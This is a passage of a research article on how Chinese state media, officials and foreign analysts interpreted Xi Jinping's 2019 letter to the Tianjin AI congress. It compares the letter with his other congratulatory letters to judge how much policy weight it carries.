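| Letter to the World Intelligence Expo, Tianjin, 20 June 2024 | Yes | China is willing to deepen cooperation on AI "development and governance" |
| Letter to the World Smart Industry Expo, Chongqing, 5 September 2025 | Yes | China attaches great importance to the "development and governance" of AI |
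| Speech in Shanghai, 17 July 2026 | Yes | Countries must answer questions about security, ethics and unequal access, and build a global system of AI governance |

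## How did state media and foreign analysts interpret the letter?

Chinese state media mostly summarised the letter, though each outlet led with a different part. No interpretation of it by a foreign analyst or journalist has come to light, and the main English-language reports from Tianjin do not connect it with the measures the United States took against the telecoms company Huawei that week.

### The English-language reports

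Xinhua opened its report with Xi's welcome to the guests, and its headline stated only that he had sent a letter. Xinhua used the same type of headline for *Xi sends congratulatory letter to int'l conference on AI, education* (2019), which China Daily's website posted less than two hours earlier.

"President stresses AI's role in growth", a China Daily article by Yang and colleagues, left out the letter's greeting and opened with its sentence on China's policy. "Growth" loosely summarizes Xi's phrase "high-quality development". Most of the article covers other topics, including Tianjin's industrial plan and an AI research institute that the server manufacturer Inspur was to set up in the city.

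Writing for CGTN, Zheng gave the letter one sentence, about scientists and industry working together to benefit people around the world, and did not mention China's economy there. Zheng gave more space to the science minister, Wang Zhigang, who told the congress that many people saw AI as the "strategic base" for leading the new technological revolution. Wang used the word "strategic" in front of foreign guests, although Xi's drafters had removed it from the letter. At the end of the article, Zheng presented ethics and regulation as concerns of the congress and unnamed officials, but did not attribute them to Xi.

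One outlet emphasized growth and the other the benefit to humanity, probably because China Daily ran a story about policy and business, while CGTN ran a feature about an exhibition. Both write for foreigners, so their audience does not explain the difference.

The organisers' press release of 22 May looks like a reworking of the China Daily article. They changed the subject of the newspaper's headline from the president to the congress, which now "Stresses AI's Role In Growth". They also reused the photo caption, Wang's remarks and most of a sentence on the 2017 AI plan. They cut Xi's appeal for exchange and cooperation, an odd choice in a text for foreign readers, although the release still mentions cooperation in its opening description of the congress and in the remarks of Li Hongzhong and Wang.

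Antara (2019), Indonesia's national news agency, carried the organisers' release under a joint credit with the newswire that distributed it. Readers might mistake the item for foreign reporting. The China Daily article, the release and the Antara item all rely on Xinhua's paraphrase of the letter, so their agreement on what Xi wrote is not independent confirmation.

### Chinese commentary and later use

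Local newspapers cover Xi's letters in a standard way. After the 2024 letter to the World Intelligence Expo, Chongqing Daily (2024) reported a "warm response" (热烈反响) across the city, a joint host. People there agreed that the letter had "pointed out the direction" for Chongqing's smart industries and that they should study its spirit. The reporters quoted two sentences of the letter, and Deng Song, an official in the city's high-tech zone, described the zone's plans for AI. In Tianjin, according to 北方网, the Party secretary said the letter was a great encouragement. Such coverage shows officials connecting their existing projects to Xi's words, but it offers little interpretation of those words.

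Tianjin's newspapers very likely did the same in 2019. No commentary by Tianjin Daily or the national People's Daily on the letter has turned up, but they may still have published some, since even Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the letter is hard to find online.

Few English-language sources describe what Tianjin did with the letter afterwards. Li Hongzhong spoke again at the next congress, in June 2020. In almost the same words he had used after reading out Xi's letter, he promised that the city would "embrace the new era of intelligence", and he called intelligent technology the core driving force of Tianjin's high-quality development. The organisers' account of his speech (World Intelligence Congress, 2020) contains no reference to the letter. "Driving force" and "high-quality development" both appear in the letter, but they were such common official terms by then that Li could have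 taken them from elsewhere.

The organisers also left the letter out of an English summary of the 2019 congress that they put on their website in 2020. The summary began with the event's "high specification", an obvious place to mention a message from the president. It listed the nine organising bodies, the UN's involvement and 15 corporate partners, followed by 521,000 exhibition visitors and 145 signed projects worth 121 billion yuan. These texts were for foreign readers and possible investors. Tianjin officials may well have cited the letter in Chinese, particularly at Party meetings.

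Chinese officials cite such letters. Within months of the Shanghai letter's publication, Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cited it in a lecture to the standing committee of China's legislature, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). He opened with Xi's points about a smarter economy, better public services and better city management. He left out Xi's list of problems there, but later discussed law and ethics at some length in his own words. A citation like this is good evidence of what the speaker wanted to support, but it doesn't reliably reflect the balance of the letter.

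Chinese writers who want to cite Xi's authority on AI in general can use his Politburo speech, which is fuller than the Tianjin letter. A study article written at least four years after the Tianjin congress, and reposted by the technology news site Laoyaoba, plainly draws on the speech. It contains the "lead goose" image, the description of AI as a lever for winning the technological competition, and the phrase about the international political and economic landscape, all of which appear in the speech but not in the letter.

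### Foreign analysts

The letter does not seem to have prompted debate among foreign analysts. Reuters, the South China Morning Post, DigiChina, CSET, the Carnegie Endowment, the Berlin institute MERICS and Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter, ChinAI, all cover Chinese technology policy closely, but none has a known article about the letter. There is also no known academic paper that interprets it, though a passing mention may exist somewhere.

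The most likely reason is that these analysts had already seen the longer version. DigiChina published its translation of Xinhua's summary of the Politburo speech five days after the session, and ChinAI carried part of Tan's lecture that autumn. Anyone who had read the speech would have found almost nothing new in the Tianjin letter. Xinhua's English report gave readers even less to work with, because it left out the technical half of the main passage. DigiChina's editors had complained in 2018 that official media often give much less detail in English.

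Foreign journalists did interpret Xi's remarks on AI in July 2026, when he spoke in person at the Shanghai conference. Fortune (2026) quoted an attendee who took the speech as a signal that China could be a reliable partner for developing countries, and Vaid described it as AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. Those readings don't show what Xi meant in 2019, because they concern a long speech given seven years later, after the United States had organised its allies around AI supply chains.

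### The measures against Huawei

On 15 May 2019 the US Commerce Department announced that it would add Huawei to its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed firms without a licence. Less than a day later, Li Hongzhong read out Xi's letter at the congress, where Huawei was a commercial partner. Readers may naturally look for a connection between the two events.

Xinhua, Yang and colleagues, and Zheng do not mention Huawei. The organisers name it twice in their release, as a partner and as one of the companies that signed agreements with Tianjin.

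The wording is also evidence against a connection. Xi had used most of the main passage in October 2018, more than six months before the announcement, so those sentences cannot have been a reply to it. The drafters could still have made a last-minute change, but nothing in the published text looks like one.

Two other remarks Xi made in 2019 read far more like a response to American pressure than anything in the Tianjin letter does. The 2023 collection, which an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has put online, includes more from his visit to the rare-earth company on 20 May, where he said that companies needed their own intellectual property and core technologies to survive fierce competition. On 28 June he told the G20 summit that cooperation on innovation should overcome "man-made barriers" (人为藩篱). He names neither Huawei nor the United States in these excerpts.

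### How much weight can the letter bear?

Xi sends many of these letters. The collection has excerpts from fifteen that he wrote to conferences and expos between 16 May and 29 October 2019, including the one to Tianjin. That is about one every eleven days. Nine date from October, seven of them from between the 11th and the 21st. The true total must be higher, since the collection covers only science and technology. The count also excludes his anniversary letter to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a reply to agricultural universities, because neither was addressed to a conference.

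Some of the Tianjin wording looks routine when the fifteen letters are read together. Ten mention a "new round" of technological revolution. In nine, counting a line that Xinhua reported from the letter on AI and education, Xi writes that China attaches great importance to something. He says this about big data, manufacturing, the industrial internet and technical standards, among other subjects. His remark that AI was affecting global governance is also less distinctive than it looks, because in October he wrote much the same about the digital economy and about science and technology as a whole.

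Eight of those nine letters describe China as attaching great importance to the subject of the event. The exception is the Tianjin letter, in which Xi told an AI congress that China attaches great importance to "innovative development". This wording is weak evidence that the leadership had cooled on AI, because the same sentence goes on to call new-generation AI a driving force for science, industry and the productive forces.

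Analysts treat some of Xi's routine appearances as signals, especially the Politburo study sessions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says in a note to *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, its translation of the April 2025 session on AI, that the choice of topic "can signal" which issues the senior leaders consider most important. In 2007, Yiyi Lu, a scholar whom DigiChina quotes, listed sending signals to lower officials among the sessions' uses, along with building consensus, helping to carry out policy and improving the leaders' image.

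This reasoning applies only weakly to congratulatory letters. The Politburo can choose any subject for its few study sessions, so a session on AI takes a place that another subject could have had. A letter takes much less of the leaders' time, and the event's organisers have already chosen its subject. Xi can decline to write, so a letter is some sign of favour, but in 2019 he also wrote to events on electric cars and the marine economy. Lu's last item also applies to letters, since part of their purpose is surely to make the event, and Xi, look important.

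The case for taking the letter seriously rests on its wording, since officials who are expected to learn Xi's phrases will notice when one changes. The letter is an official text in Xi's name, and the Party has continued to use such texts for teaching. The 2023 collection, produced as material for a study campaign, includes the Tianjin letter. China Daily's language-learning site reprinted Xinhua's report of the Guiyang letter, with Xi's sentences in English and Chinese, in a series whose title puns on his surname and the word for "study".

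The letters' regular form makes them easy to compare. Xi wrote that AI is leading the new technological revolution in only two of the fifteen, the letters of 16 May to Tianjin and to the educators in Beijing. He did not give that role to electric vehicles or the industrial internet when he wrote to conferences on those technologies. The claim also matches what he had told the Politburo, so it is more likely to reflect a settled view than a drafter's politeness.

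Readers can also compare letters from several years. Xi still called AI a driving force in his 2024 letter to the Tianjin expo. In the 2025 letter, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised it, he began with AI's rapid evolution and wrote that it was "reshaping the global industrial landscape". Such a change is worth following up in longer documents, where Xi or his ministries may explain it.
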